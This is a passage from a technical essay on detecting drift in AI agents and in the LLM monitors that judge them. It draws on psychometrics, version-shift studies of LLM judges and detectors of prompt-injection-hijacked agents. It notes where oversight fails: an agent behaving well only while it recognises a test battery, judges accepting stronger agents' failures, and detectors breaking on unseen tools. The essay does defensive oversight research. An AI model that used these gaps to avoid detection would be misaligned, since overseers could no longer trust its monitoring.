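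The steps of a trace depend on each other far more. An agent that misreads a file at step 3 may edit the wrong function at step 4 and run the wrong test at step 5. Suppose each of 20 steps has a 10% chance of looking odd, and a monitor flags traces with five or more odd steps. If the steps are independent, it flags 4% of normal traces. If they come in four independent blocks of five, and the steps in each block either all look odd or all look normal, it flags 34%. The average number of odd steps is two in both cases.

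An operator can measure the dependence. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) does this for criteria, using a judge's marks on 48 attempts at the same prompt. It fits an IRT model, subtracts the model's predictions, and correlates the residuals for each pair of criteria. It then runs the same analysis on simulated data in which the criteria are independent, and flags pairs whose correlation exceeds 95% of the simulated ones. Doing the same for agents would take dozens of attempts at one task. The steps would also have to correspond between attempts, and they often won't, because agents can solve the same task in different ways.

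The simplest way to avoid the problem is to count a whole task as one item. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) do this for programming agents in *Agent Psychometrics*, where the chance of success is

P(success) = logistic(model ability + scaffold ability − task difficulty)

If only the final outcome is scored, a long trace yields a single pass or fail. A person-fit statistic then needs dozens of traces before it can find anything, and it can't show which step went wrong. It also counts an agent that cheats its way past the final check as successful.

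### Tasks with unknown difficulty

To compute l_z, the operator must know how likely a normal agent is to succeed at each task. Benchmark results provide this because many agents have tried the same tasks, but in ordinary use a developer's request may occur only once. Ge and colleagues tried to predict the difficulty of tasks from their content. On two benchmarks held out of training, their best predictions of which agents would succeed at which tasks had AUROCs of 0.70 and 0.74, compared with 0.91 when they estimated difficulty from real results. Their predictors could also use each task's reference solution and automated tests, which ordinary requests lack.

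Similar requests aren't necessarily the same item either. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compared questions from MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, with their translations. After allowing for overall ability, 21% of the questions worked differently in Spanish than in English, and 69% did in Swahili. The average shift in difficulty for Swahili was 2.67 logits, enough to turn a 90% chance of success into 38%. Two similar programming requests may differ just as much in difficulty if one involves tidy code and the other neglected code.

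Missing data cause another difficulty. IRT can compare examinees who answered different items, as long as the reasons for the gaps have nothing to do with how they would have answered. Data from agents violate this assumption in two ways. Users learn which agent is good and give it the harder jobs, and an agent's own choices determine which situations it meets. An agent that never opens the customer database leaves no record of how it would have handled the data. Even on fixed benchmarks, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had complete scores for only 134 of their 192 models.

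### Few models, many copies

Human tests often have thousands of examinees for calibration, whereas 192 is a large sample for language models. With so few, an item can separate strong from weak models almost perfectly by chance, which makes its estimated discrimination far too high. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into halves and picked the 25 most discriminating HarmBench items in one half. In the other half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Adding prior distributions that pulled back extreme estimates raised this to 76%.

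This affects l_z because it weights each item by its log-odds, which in this model is discrimination × (ability − difficulty). If the analyst's estimate of discrimination is twice the true value, the item gets twice the weight it should, and a normal language model that happens to fail it looks more aberrant than it is. More complicated statistical models need even more data. Luo and colleagues could not get stable estimates when they fitted all 11 of their medical topics together using data from 71 models.

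The number of truly different models is smaller than it looks. Hardy and colleagues use the term "pseudo-replication" for leaderboards in which many entries are modified versions of a few base models. Treating these entries as independent exaggerates the precision of the results and pulls the norms toward the largest families. The 192 models above included 36 from Alibaba's Qwen family. Strugatski and Alexandron counted 20 runs of each chatbot as 20 students, which makes their significance levels hard to trust.

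A standard formula shows how little copies add:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Twenty runs with a correlation of 0.9 between them are equivalent to 1.1 independent runs. A company that runs 10,000 copies of one agent can learn a lot about how that agent varies from run to run, but almost nothing about how it compares with other agents.

An update makes the shortage worse. The method of Ge and colleagues can estimate the ability of a new combination if it already has data on both the model and the scaffold, but not if either is new. They also warn that the abilities of the model and the scaffold may no longer be additive as companies train models together with specialised scaffolds. If Ronacher's guess about how Anthropic trained the newer Claude models is right, that training is an example.

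### A fixed battery of short tasks

An operator can restore many of the missing conditions by giving the agent the same short tasks at regular intervals, each from a fresh start. The items are then fixed, the data have no gaps, and a mistake in one task can't spread to the next. Repeated runs of an unchanged agent show how much its results normally vary, so the operator can set a threshold for detecting change without data from hundreds of other agents.

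Such a battery needn't be expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running an agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, at $350 to $500. If cost is proportional to the number of tasks, 40 tasks would cost $28 to $40. But a battery that small would detect only large changes. At best, when each task has a 50% chance of success, the standard error of an ability estimate is about 0.32 logits. The difference between two occasions would then have to reach about 0.9 logits to be significant, equivalent to a fall in the success rate from 50% to 29%. The battery would therefore reveal the 1.69-logit shift from uniform caution, but not the shift of roughly 0.3 logits from selective caution. Detecting a change of 0.35 logits even half the time would take about 250 tasks on each occasion.

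The operator could also run l_z on the battery, or compare the result of each task with a stored one, as in the fingerprint test. Both methods can find changes that don't change the total score. But they wouldn't show which of last week's sessions went wrong, and an agent that recognises the battery might behave well only while taking it.

Short tasks also miss faults that appear only in long sessions. A set of ten-minute tasks would not have triggered the Claude Code bug of March 26, which affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.

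## Does the automated monitor itself drift?

The standards applied by a monitor that runs on a language model can change whenever its operator or supplier changes the model or its instructions. The most detailed evidence comes from essay scoring, where all five version changes in one large audit altered how harshly the model marked. Studies of models that judge research proposals and agents' work suggest the same, but judging the quality of work is a different task from a monitor's job of identifying deviant behaviour.

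### Twelve models mark the same essays

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) treated language models as exam raters and fixed the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data. Twelve models from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored every essay. Each model marked each essay three times.

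On ENEM's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below them. Yet their correlations with the human scores were nearly the same (.50 and .53), and all twelve models' correlations fell between .47 and .56.

Human raters also differ in severity, but in ASAP the two trained raters' averages differed by about 1% of the score range, while the models' averages spanned 15% to 33%. Eleven models will tend to spread further than two human raters, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, and the models' was 8 to 15 times as large as the human raters'.

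### What correlation misses

A correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so adding a constant to every score in one set doesn't change it. Suppose people give three essays 400, 600 and 800 points. One model gives them 430, 630 and 830, and another gives them 211, 411 and 611. Both correlate perfectly with the human scores. But if the pass mark is 600, the first model passes two essays and the second passes only one.

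A monitor with a fixed flagging threshold has the same problem. Take the earlier example of 10,000 sessions, 20 of them deviant, and assume again that the scores of normal and deviant sessions follow normal curves with the same spread. If an update moves every score by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays put, the results are:

| Monitor after the update | True flags | False flags | Precision |
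|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient | 16 | 24 | 40% |
| Unchanged | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| Harsher | 19 | 338 | 5% |

The harsher monitor catches one more deviant session but more than triples the reviewers' work. The lenient one misses about four deviant sessions instead of two, yet it looks like an improvement to anyone who tracks precision. All three monitors have the same AUROC because the order of the scores hasn't changed.

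The operator could instead flag the most suspicious 1% of each week's sessions, which would cancel a uniform shift in the monitor's severity. But the number of flags would then stay the same even in a week when deviance tripled.

### Five changes of version

Sunkavalli compared four pairs of successive versions and one pair from different generations of Llama. Agreement here means weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A positive shift means the newer model is more lenient.

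| Version change | Shift in points | Correlation with human scores | Agreement with human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | .51 to .51 | .32 to .36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | .51 to .53 | .36 to .25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | .55 to .56 | .36 to .35 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | .47 to .50 | .18 to .33 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | .50 to .53 | .38 to .38 |

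All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, even after correcting for the number of comparisons. They had no common direction. Sonnet became more lenient at one step and much harsher at the next.

The preregistered hypothesis was that weighted kappa would stay within .02 despite these shifts in severity. The data refuted it, as kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs, though the result for Llama was inconclusive. This is mildly reassuring, because an operator who tracks weighted kappa would often notice a change. Correlation would have been much less useful, since it rose slightly from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 while the scores fell by 133 points.

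All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so a shift could come from the model or from the software that serves it. The service also withdrew Sunkavalli's access to Sonnet 4 partway through the study. An operator should store a monitor's old scores along with the traces, because the old version may not be available to reproduce those scores.

Changing the instructions can also change a monitor's judgments. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the marking guide, the ranking of the models by severity stayed much the same in Portuguese but changed considerably in English. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of how to tell a drifting judge from a drifting system, created judge drift both by substituting a smaller model and by giving the same model a stricter prompt. An edited prompt should therefore count as a new version of the monitor.

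### Repeating the judgement

Averaging a monitor's scores over several runs can make them more repeatable, but repeatable scores can still differ from a trained rater's. In Sunkavalli's audit, one or two readings were enough to make every model's scores highly repeatable. On three of the four ASAP essay sets, though, even the best model came no closer to a trained rater's scores than the other trained rater did.

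Averaging reduces only the error that varies from one reading to the next. On ENEM, this error had a variance of 1,877, which averaging three readings reduces to 626. Averaging does not reduce the models' individual disagreements about particular essays, which had a variance of 3,471, or a model's overall severity. After three readings, Sonnet 4.6 had a typical error (root mean square error) of 243 points, and its average bias of 189 points accounts for 60% of the squared error.

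Much of the random variation came from the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how freely a model varies its answers. At a temperature of zero, one model gave identical scores every time, though this consistency is no evidence that the scores are right.

### How many anchors are enough?

To detect a shift, an operator can have the old and new versions score the same anchor set and test whether the average difference is zero. Each essay is compared with itself, so differences in quality between essays cancel out. With 20 essays, this test detected each of four of Sunkavalli's five shifts in at least 86% of samples. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift took about 100 essays, with which the test found it in 99% of samples. When the version had not changed, the test raised a false alarm 4% to 6% of the time.

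A rough formula for a power of 80% at the 5% level is:

number of anchors = 7.8 × (standard deviation of the differences / shift)²

If the differences between versions have a standard deviation of 60 points, detecting a 30-point shift takes about 31 essays and detecting a 15-point shift takes about 125. Halving the shift quadruples the number of essays needed, so the operator must first decide how large a shift would matter. Tracking weighted kappa on the same essays is less efficient. With 20 essays, this method detected even the 133-point Sonnet shift only 77% of the time, and a change in kappa does not show whether the model has become harsher or more lenient.

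These numbers come from essays with detailed scores. A monitor that only passes or flags a trace gives much less information. In the 10,000-session example, the harsher version flags 3.4% of normal traces instead of 1%. On 20 normal anchors, that averages 0.7 flags instead of 0.2, a difference nobody would notice. Even if every changed verdict goes in the same direction, a standard sign test needs at least six to reach significance. At these rates, getting six would take about 250 normal traces on average. The operator can avoid most of that effort by recording the monitor's underlying score, or by choosing anchors close to the threshold, where verdicts are most likely to change.

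### What calibration leaves behind

Calibration means adjusting a model's scores to match human ones. The simplest version measures the average gap between the two on a few anchor essays and adds it to the model's scores. In Sunkavalli's tests on ENEM, this lowered the models' typical error from 191 points to 167 with 10 anchors, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Fitting a straight line to 100 anchors instead lowered it to 154. Most of the improvement came from the first ten anchors, and a large error remained even with 100.

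The consequences are clearest at a pass mark. With a cut-off of 600 points, Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though their human scores were passes. Calibration with 100 anchors reduced this to 10%, but another 16% now passed despite failing human scores, so about a quarter of the essays still got a different result from the human scores. Some of those errors may be the human raters' own, but Sunkavalli concludes that none of the models is fit to make pass-or-fail decisions unassisted.

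Calibrating each version separately works well for averages. It reduced the false 133-point decline between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 to 0.1 points on average, and to within 13 points in 95% of simulated cases. Calibration can't correct a model that is too harsh on some essays and too lenient on others. A correction also may not transfer to other material. Changing from five separate marks to one overall mark moved severity by up to 0.79 standard deviations on the same essays.

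Another rater effect is halo, in which a general impression influences marks that should be separate. When Sunkavalli had models and people mark the same essays on the same criteria, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone human rater. An earlier comparison had suggested the opposite, that the models showed at least as much halo as trained people, but it used different essays and criteria for the two groups. Sunkavalli treats the question of whether models or people show more halo as unresolved. Asking the models for each mark in a separate request roughly halved the halo, which could help a monitor that rates an agent's honesty and carefulness together.

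### Judges of research proposals and code

Sunkavalli's results all concern essays. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested judges on machine-learning research proposals, using three pairs of models with publicly downloadable weights. They recorded the exact weights of each version, so a change in a hosting service could not explain the differences.

Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5. Mistral Small 3.2 gave the same score to 93% of 300 proposals, though it wrote a specific rationale for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones, so it failed only at turning what it read into a score. On 48 code-review cases, the same version could still tell good work from bad. A monitor could therefore pass a check on one kind of task and be useless on another.

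The average difference between Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 hides larger differences in opposite directions. On the proposals outside the anchor set, Gemma 4 was only 0.11 standard deviations harsher on average, and the difference could have been chance. But it was 0.80 standard deviations harsher on the weakest third of the proposals and 0.43 more lenient on the strongest third, so adding a constant to every score couldn't correct both groups.

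Anchors can also overestimate or underestimate a shift. Gemma's shift was 0.30 standard deviations on the 48 anchors, nearly three times as large as on the other proposals. The change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 produced a smaller shift on the anchors (0.45) than on the wider set (0.73). Anchors are good for detecting that a judge has changed, but estimating the size of the change requires a sample that resembles the real work.

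Zhang and Yang propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge goes into use. The operator first tests whether the new judge can still tell good work from bad, and rejects it if it can't. If the new judge's ranking of cases differs from the old judge's by more than the old judge's rankings vary between runs, the operator rescores the old cases or keeps the old judge. Calibration is enough only if the scores have merely shifted. Zhang and Yang set the cut-offs after seeing some of the data. The check gave plausible diagnoses for two later version changes, but it still needs a trial in ordinary use.

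### A fixed judge and a changing agent

A monitor's error rate can change even if the monitor does not. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) had three fixed judges assess patches from 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 software problems, with the software tests as the reference. The judges were more likely to accept failing patches from stronger agents, even when the patches were for the same problem. Perhaps a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to see. Eight more configurations, built on different agent software, showed the same association on the same 250 problems.

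Suppose 70% of the old agent's patches work, and a judge accepts 90% of the working patches and 30% of the failed ones. The judge accepts 72% overall. The new agent's patches also work 70% of the time, but its failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 40% of them. The acceptance rate rises to 75%, an apparent gain of three points.

Correcting for the old error rates makes this worse. The usual formula is:

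estimated success rate = (acceptance rate − false acceptance rate) / (true acceptance rate − false acceptance rate)

It gives the correct 70% for the old agent but (0.75 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 75%, for the new one, so the false gain has grown to five points. In Li's data, applying the old calibration to a new version raised the typical comparison error from 3.8 to 19.5 points, although part of that increase came from noise in the estimated error rates.

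No set of old traces would have revealed this, because the judges treated the old work exactly as before. An anchor set can show that a monitor is stable, but measuring its accuracy on a new agent requires fresh traces from that agent. Li's judges looked for failure at a task, so the result may not apply to deviance. If it does, a monitor would miss more of the deviant behaviour of more capable agents.

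### Do the human reviewers drift?

Calibration treats the human labels as fixed, but the reviewers who supply them can drift too. Suppose a monitor's scores average 50 points below the reviewers' in January, so the operator adds 50. By June, the reviewers have become 20 points more lenient and the monitor has not changed. A new calibration sample shows a gap of 70 points. The operator wrongly concludes that the monitor has become harsher and raises the correction from 50 to 70, which adds the reviewers' new leniency to the monitor's corrected scores.

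Sunkavalli's study has a similar weakness. The ENEM reference is one set of scores per essay from unnamed markers on public websites. The claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh depends on those markers, though the 219-point spread doesn't, since it compares the models with one another.

The evidence that people drift comes from the examinations described earlier. Those raters had training and a detailed marking guide, and their drift sometimes had a tiny effect on students' results. People who review agents' traces may have neither training nor a guide, so they could drift more.

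A change in the material can also make reviewers less accurate. Li cites a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues, which found that training a model on human feedback can make people more likely to accept its wrong answers. Fresh human labels would not reveal this problem, because the people supplying them would make the same mistakes.

An operator can check for drift by mixing old traces into the reviewers' normal work without marking them as old. Suppose reviewers called 40 of 100 traces deviant in January and 30 of the same 100 deviant in June. Twelve verdicts changed from deviant to normal, and 2 changed the other way. If the reviewers' standards had not changed, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3% of the time.

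The choice of cases matters because people and models struggle with different ones. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by eight people and by 17 small language models. They estimated how hard each summary was to judge by measuring how far its ratings were from the fitted model's predictions. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at .37, but their measures of difficulty correlated at only .15 for individual criteria. Among only the three expert raters and the larger models, the rank correlation rose to .69 for quality but stayed near .09 for difficulty.

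The models more often had difficulty checking whether a summary matched its source, while the people more often had difficulty judging whether it read coherently. Cong and colleagues collected the model ratings only once, so their study can't show drift. But it suggests that an anchor set of cases people find clear could leave out many of the cases where a model is least reliable.

### The drift check in Qualixar OS

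Some agent software already includes a check for drifting judges. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Qualixar OS*, describes a system for running teams of agents in which language models judge the agents' output. For each judge, the system compares the current distribution of scores with a reference distribution from an earlier period. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD = ½ KL(reference, mixture) + ½ KL(current, mixture)

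The mixture is the average of the two distributions, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. If the result exceeds 0.877, the system suspends the judge from voting.

That threshold is extremely high. If a judge flagged 1% of traces in the reference period and flags 90% now, the divergence is 0.72 and the system takes no action. If a judge used to give five scores equally often and now gives one of them 93% of the time, much like Mistral Small 3.2, the divergence is only 0.44. For scores that follow a normal curve, the average would have to move by about 3.7 standard deviations to reach the threshold. With natural logarithms, the divergence can't exceed 0.693, so the check would never trigger.

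Bhardwaj takes the number from an earlier paper and says it was calibrated on 18,000 agent sessions. The earlier paper uses the same symbol, Θ, for a "reliability index", so the number may originally have measured something else. Bhardwaj's paper reports 2,821 software tests but no experiment on whether the system detects a drifting judge.

The larger problem, which a lower threshold would not fix, is that the scores come from live work. If the agents receive harder tasks and do worse, a steady judge will give lower scores, and the system could suspend it even though its scores are accurate. If at least half the judges cross the threshold together, the system resets their reference distributions using a reserved set of examples. That is right when the judges have all drifted, but a real decline in the agents' work would also shift all the judges' scores at once.

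Bhardwaj also acknowledges that unusual judging during the reference period would contaminate the baseline. The reserved examples would be more useful as an anchor set that every judge rescores regularly, with the system computing the divergence from those scores.

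## How can drift be told apart from legitimate change?

The share of Florida's fourth-graders who passed the state writing test fell from 81% in 2011 to 27% in 2012. ClickOrlando's *Passing score lowered for FCAT writing exam* gives a similar fall for eighth-graders, from 82% to 33%. The cause was probably stricter standards rather than worse writing. The state had begun to expect better punctuation, capitalisation, spelling and sentence structure, and it had also raised the pass mark from 3.5 to 4 out of 6. *Florida Writing Tests Set Off Alarms; State Board Sets New Cut Score* (Ujifusa, 2012) reports that the State Board of Education responded to the results by voting unanimously to lower the pass mark to 3.

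A pass rate falls if pupils write worse, if raters apply a stricter standard or if the pass mark goes up. The effect of the pass mark is easy to remove by counting how many 2012 essays reached the old mark of 3.5. To separate the other two causes, Florida would have needed its 2012 raters to score some 2011 essays.

### Rescoring old answers

Testing programmes call this trend scoring, with the old answers as the anchor set. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, which tracks what American pupils know, has scoring software that shows current raters a pool of answers with scores from an earlier assessment. In 2020, for instance, raters rescored answers that nine-year-olds had given in a 2012 reading assessment, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*. (NCES is the National Center for Education Statistics, which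 runs NAEP.)

Two raters rarely agree on everything, so NCES compares the agreement between old and new scores with the agreement between raters in the original year. Raters should agree almost every time on a simple two-point mathematics question, but 60% agreement is acceptable on a complex six-point writing task.

The programme also has to choose which answers to rescore. It can sample them in proportion to how often each score occurred, take equal numbers from every score level, or mix the two. NAEP uses a mixture, partly to get enough examples of the rare scores to identify raters' mistakes and retrain the raters.

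The operator of a monitor has the same reason to favour rare cases, but doing so can make a steady monitor appear to drift. Suppose a monitor flagged 1% of last month's traces. Its verdicts vary a little between runs, so a second run flags only 70% of those traces again. If its standards are steady, its overall flag rate stays at 1%, so it must also flag about 0.3% of the traces it passed the first time. The operator builds an anchor set from 100 flagged and 100 unflagged traces. The unchanged monitor will flag about 70 of the 200 instead of 100, and an ordinary paired test will indicate that it has become much more lenient. This happens because some of the original flags were borderline verdicts that landed just over the threshold, and these tend to fall below it on a second run. In a random sample of traces, about as many verdicts would change from pass to flag as from flag to pass.

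Donoghue and Sgammato illustrate the problem with an example in which raters give half of all rescored answers a 1 and half a 2, whatever the original scores were. If the sample contains 50 old 1s and 50 old 2s, the average score doesn't change. If it contains 10 old 1s and 90 old 2s, the average falls by 0.4, and with 80 old 1s and 20 old 2s it rises by 0.3. The same raters therefore look steady, harsh or lenient depending on the sample. Measures of agreement have this weakness too. *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) showed that the choice of answers alone can raise or lower kappa.

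### Comparing like with like

The solution is to analyse each original score level separately. It requires a second score for some answers from the original occasion. For all the answers that first received a 3, say, the analyst compares the second scores from that time with the scores that current raters give. The two sets of scores should have the same average if the standard is the same, however many 3s the sample contains. To get one overall result, the analyst can combine the levels:

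z = Σ weight × (new average − original second average) / √(Σ weight² × standard error²)

The sum runs over the original score levels, and each weight is the share of answers at that level. The standard error is for the difference at each level.

For the monitor, the operator would compare results on traces that the old version flagged on its first run. Suppose the old version flags 70 of 100 such traces on its second run. If the new version flags 68 of another 100, there is no sign of a change. If it flags 55, the difference is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 6.8, so z for that level is −2.2, which suggests that the new version is more lenient.

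Donoghue and Sgammato tested both kinds of analysis on simulated scores, with 1,000 data sets for each of 78,750 combinations of conditions. The number of rescored answers ranged from 50 to 1,000. The ordinary paired test worked properly only with proportional samples. It raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers from each level, and usually too many with a mixture. A larger sample doesn't help, because the bias stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

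The separate-level analysis worked with all three kinds of sample. Its average false-positive rate was between 1.2% and 2.2%, depending on the version, which is below the usual 5%. On average, it detected 75% to 79% of real changes, but it almost always detected large shifts and often missed small ones in samples of 50 answers. Treating the scores as ranks instead of numbers made little difference.

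Donoghue and Sgammato note that the same issues arise when one automated scoring engine replaces another, even if the new engine is an improved version of the old one. An operator who plans to replace a monitor should therefore run the old version twice on a sample of traces before that version becomes unavailable.

The average score can also stay the same when raters begin to avoid the ends of the scale. If the original raters gave each score from 1 to 4 to 25 answers, and current raters give those scores to 15, 35, 35 and 15 answers, the average is still 2.5. *On the Performance of the Marginal Homogeneity Test to Detect Rater Drift* (Sgammato and Donoghue, 2018) compared the paired t test with Stuart's Q, a statistic that compares how often each score occurs on the two occasions. The t test had little power to detect balanced changes like this one, while Q had good power throughout and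 detected almost everything the t test did.

In 2025, however, Donoghue and Sgammato tested Q on samples with equal or mixed numbers from each level and found that it also raised far too many false alarms. Q has no version that treats each level separately. An analyst who suspects opposite changes at different levels can square the results for each level before adding them, so that they don't cancel out.

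### When the question changes

Rescoring shows whether the raters have changed, but a test item's difficulty or other properties can also change between occasions, which is called item parameter drift. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* lists changes in teaching and exposure of the item as causes.

Suppose schools add probability to the curriculum, and the difficulty of a question on it falls from 0.5 to −0.5 logits. A pupil with an ability of 0.5 logits now has a 73% chance of answering correctly instead of 50%. If rescored answers show that the raters have not drifted, and pupils do no better on other questions, the change is specific to this question. The pupils have learned something, but a programme that still used the old difficulty would overestimate their general ability.

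If the question had leaked instead, its difficulty could have fallen by the same amount. The size of the drop can't distinguish good teaching from cheating, but a copy of the new curriculum might. When the answers to an item follow markedly different curves in different years, NCES may scale the item separately for each year, as if it were two different items. This protects the comparison between years, whatever the reason for the change.

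Tasks in a fixed battery for agents can also drift. A task may be easy for a new model because the model's training data included the solution, or because the agent now has a tool that completes most of the task.

### Why a well-behaved agent changes

Agents have more legitimate reasons to change than examinees do. A new model version may take fewer steps or explain itself differently. New instructions may require the agent to run tests before every edit, which adds commands to every trace. With a better search tool, one query can replace ten file reads. An agent with a memory of past sessions may skip exploring a project it has worked on before. The work itself also changes, as when a company spends a month moving its database.

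The operator may not know about every change to an agent. *Recursive Governance* (Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026), a proposal for managing agents at financial institutions, points out that a supplier can update the underlying model on its own schedule, even when the customer changes nothing. Someone can also edit an agent's instructions outside the normal approval process.

### Dividing a change between monitor, agent and workload

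Suppose the share of flagged traces rises from 1.0% to 1.8% in a month when the operator replaced the monitor. The operator runs the new monitor on a random sample of last month's traces, and it flags 1.5% of them. Only the monitor has changed between the 1.0% and 1.5% results, so 0.5 points of the rise come from the monitor. The other 0.3 points come from the agent or its workload.

To separate these two, the operator can run the old and new agents on the same tasks in identical environments and have the new monitor judge both. The workload is the more likely source of the 0.3 points if the monitor flags both agents equally often, and the agent is the more likely source if it flags the new one more often.

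This calculation assumes that the stored traces are a random sample, for the reason given above, and that they are complete. If the old traces lack information that the new ones contain, such as the agent's reasoning, that alone may make the new monitor judge them differently.

It also assumes that replacing the monitor has the same effect on old and new traces. The operator can check this if the old monitor still runs. Suppose it flags 1.1% of this month's traces:

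| | Last month's traces | This month's traces |
|---|---|---|
| Old monitor | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| New monitor | 1.5% | 1.8% |

By the first calculation, the monitor accounts for 0.5 points and the agent or workload for 0.3. But running the old monitor on the new traces first attributes only 0.1 points to the agent or workload (from 1.0% to 1.1%) and 0.7 to the monitor (from 1.1% to 1.8%). Both calculations are correct. They differ by 0.2 points because the new monitor flags something in the new traces that the old one mostly did not flag, so those points come from the change in monitor and the change in traces together. Such an interaction is plausible, since Li's fixed judges were more lenient toward the failures of stronger agents. Each share is therefore a range, 0.5 to 0.7 points for the monitor and 0.1 to 0.3 for the agent or workload, and the operator should read some of the traces on which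 the two monitors disagree.

The monitor's share of the change is easier to measure than the rest because both versions judge the same traces. If 60 of 10,000 old traces gain a flag and 10 lose one, z is 50 / √70, or 6.0. The remaining 0.3 points come from comparing two different months. With 10,000 traces from each, the standard error is 0.18 points, so the difference could easily be chance. The operator would need about 28,000 traces from each month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

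Comparing the agents on fixed tasks is even harder. If each agent performs 500 tasks and the monitor flags about 1.5% of them, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 1.5 percentage points, five times the 0.3-point effect. Equal flag rates would be very weak evidence that the agent hadn't changed. Reducing the margin to 0.3 points would take about 12,600 tasks per agent. Comparing the monitor's underlying scores instead of its flags should require far fewer tasks.

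Dividing the traces by type of task is an easier way to check for a change in workload. Suppose the new monitor flags 1% of ordinary coding sessions and 6% of database sessions in both months, while the share of database work rises from 10% to 16%. The overall flag rate then rises from 1.5% to 1.8%, entirely because the mix of tasks changed. This check works only if the task types are narrow enough. If users start giving the agent harder database jobs, the flag rate for database sessions will rise even though the agent is the same.

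### Detectors that have never seen the tools

The calculation also assumes that the monitor works equally well on both agents' traces, which may not hold if the new agent has new tools. Abbasi and colleagues measured how new tools affect the hijacked-agent detectors described earlier. They define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in the test data that use a tool also found in the detector's training data.

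In one experiment, they took the same test traces and hid a growing share of the 103 tool names. The agents' actions were exactly the same, but the detectors could no longer recognise the tools:

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False positives, all known | False positives, none known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General behaviour only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| Behaviour and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
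| Neural network reading calls in order | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 74% |

The simplest detector, which uses features such as trace length and ignores tool names, went from the worst of the three to the best as coverage fell. The rankings crossed somewhere between 78% and 48% coverage, so the reversal doesn't require a completely new set of tools. New tasks that used familiar tools caused no detectable loss.

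The main cause is that the detectors never learned to interpret unknown tools. The neural network represents each tool by a list of numbers that it adjusts during training, and it uses one extra list for unknown tools. No training trace contained an unknown tool, so training never gave that list useful values. When every tool is new, the network depends on that list at every step.

The detector that counts tools has a related problem. If it recognises none of the tools in a trace, all its counts are zero, a combination that didn't appear in its training data. In tests with a whole subject area held out, such as banking or coding, this added between 1.65 and 1.90 logits to every trace's score, which multiplied the estimated odds of an attack by five to seven regardless of what the agent did.

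Abbasi and colleagues largely fixed the network by replacing one tool name in five with the unknown-tool marker during training. After this change, its AUROC was 0.943 when all tools were known and 0.794 when none were, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

That doesn't solve every problem with thresholds. Another detector used a general language tool to convert the text of each step into numbers, so it had no untrained entry. It ranked traces well on new subject areas, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% in three of them. In the other two, it caught only 35% and 62% of attacks. Resetting a threshold to restore the usual number of alerts can also hide the problem. When Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled traces from the new area to reset the original neural network's threshold this way, the network caught only 12% to 27% of attacks,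 assuming 2% of sessions were attacks.

The detectors did worse on a different benchmark. None of those trained on AgentDrift, the synthetic collection, ranked traces from AgentDojo better than chance. Their AUROCs were between 0.47 and 0.52, compared with 0.74 to 0.996 for the same kinds of detector trained on AgentDojo itself. So the attacks in AgentDojo were detectable, but what the detectors had learned from AgentDrift didn't help. This is partly because each collection has superficial clues. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the hijacked traces and in none of the harmless ones.

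AlignmentCheck, which was not trained on either collection, had an AUROC of 0.93 on AgentDojo, perhaps because its question about the user's goal still makes sense when the tools are different. However, Meta had evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo, so this score may be somewhat inflated.

The 50% crossing point is not a general rule. These experiments cover one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and AgentDojo supplied only 392 harmless traces. When Abbasi and colleagues held out groups of tasks within AgentDojo, the simple detector did not consistently overtake the one that counted tools.

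A change in an agent's tools can cause false alarms that an anchor set of old traces would miss. The detector flags the new agent more often on the fixed tasks, so the agent seems to misbehave more, even if only the tool names have changed. Tool coverage is easy to calculate every week and needs no labels. If it has fallen sharply, the operator should test the monitor on harmless traces that use the new tools before drawing conclusions about the agent.

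### Fixed and updating baselines

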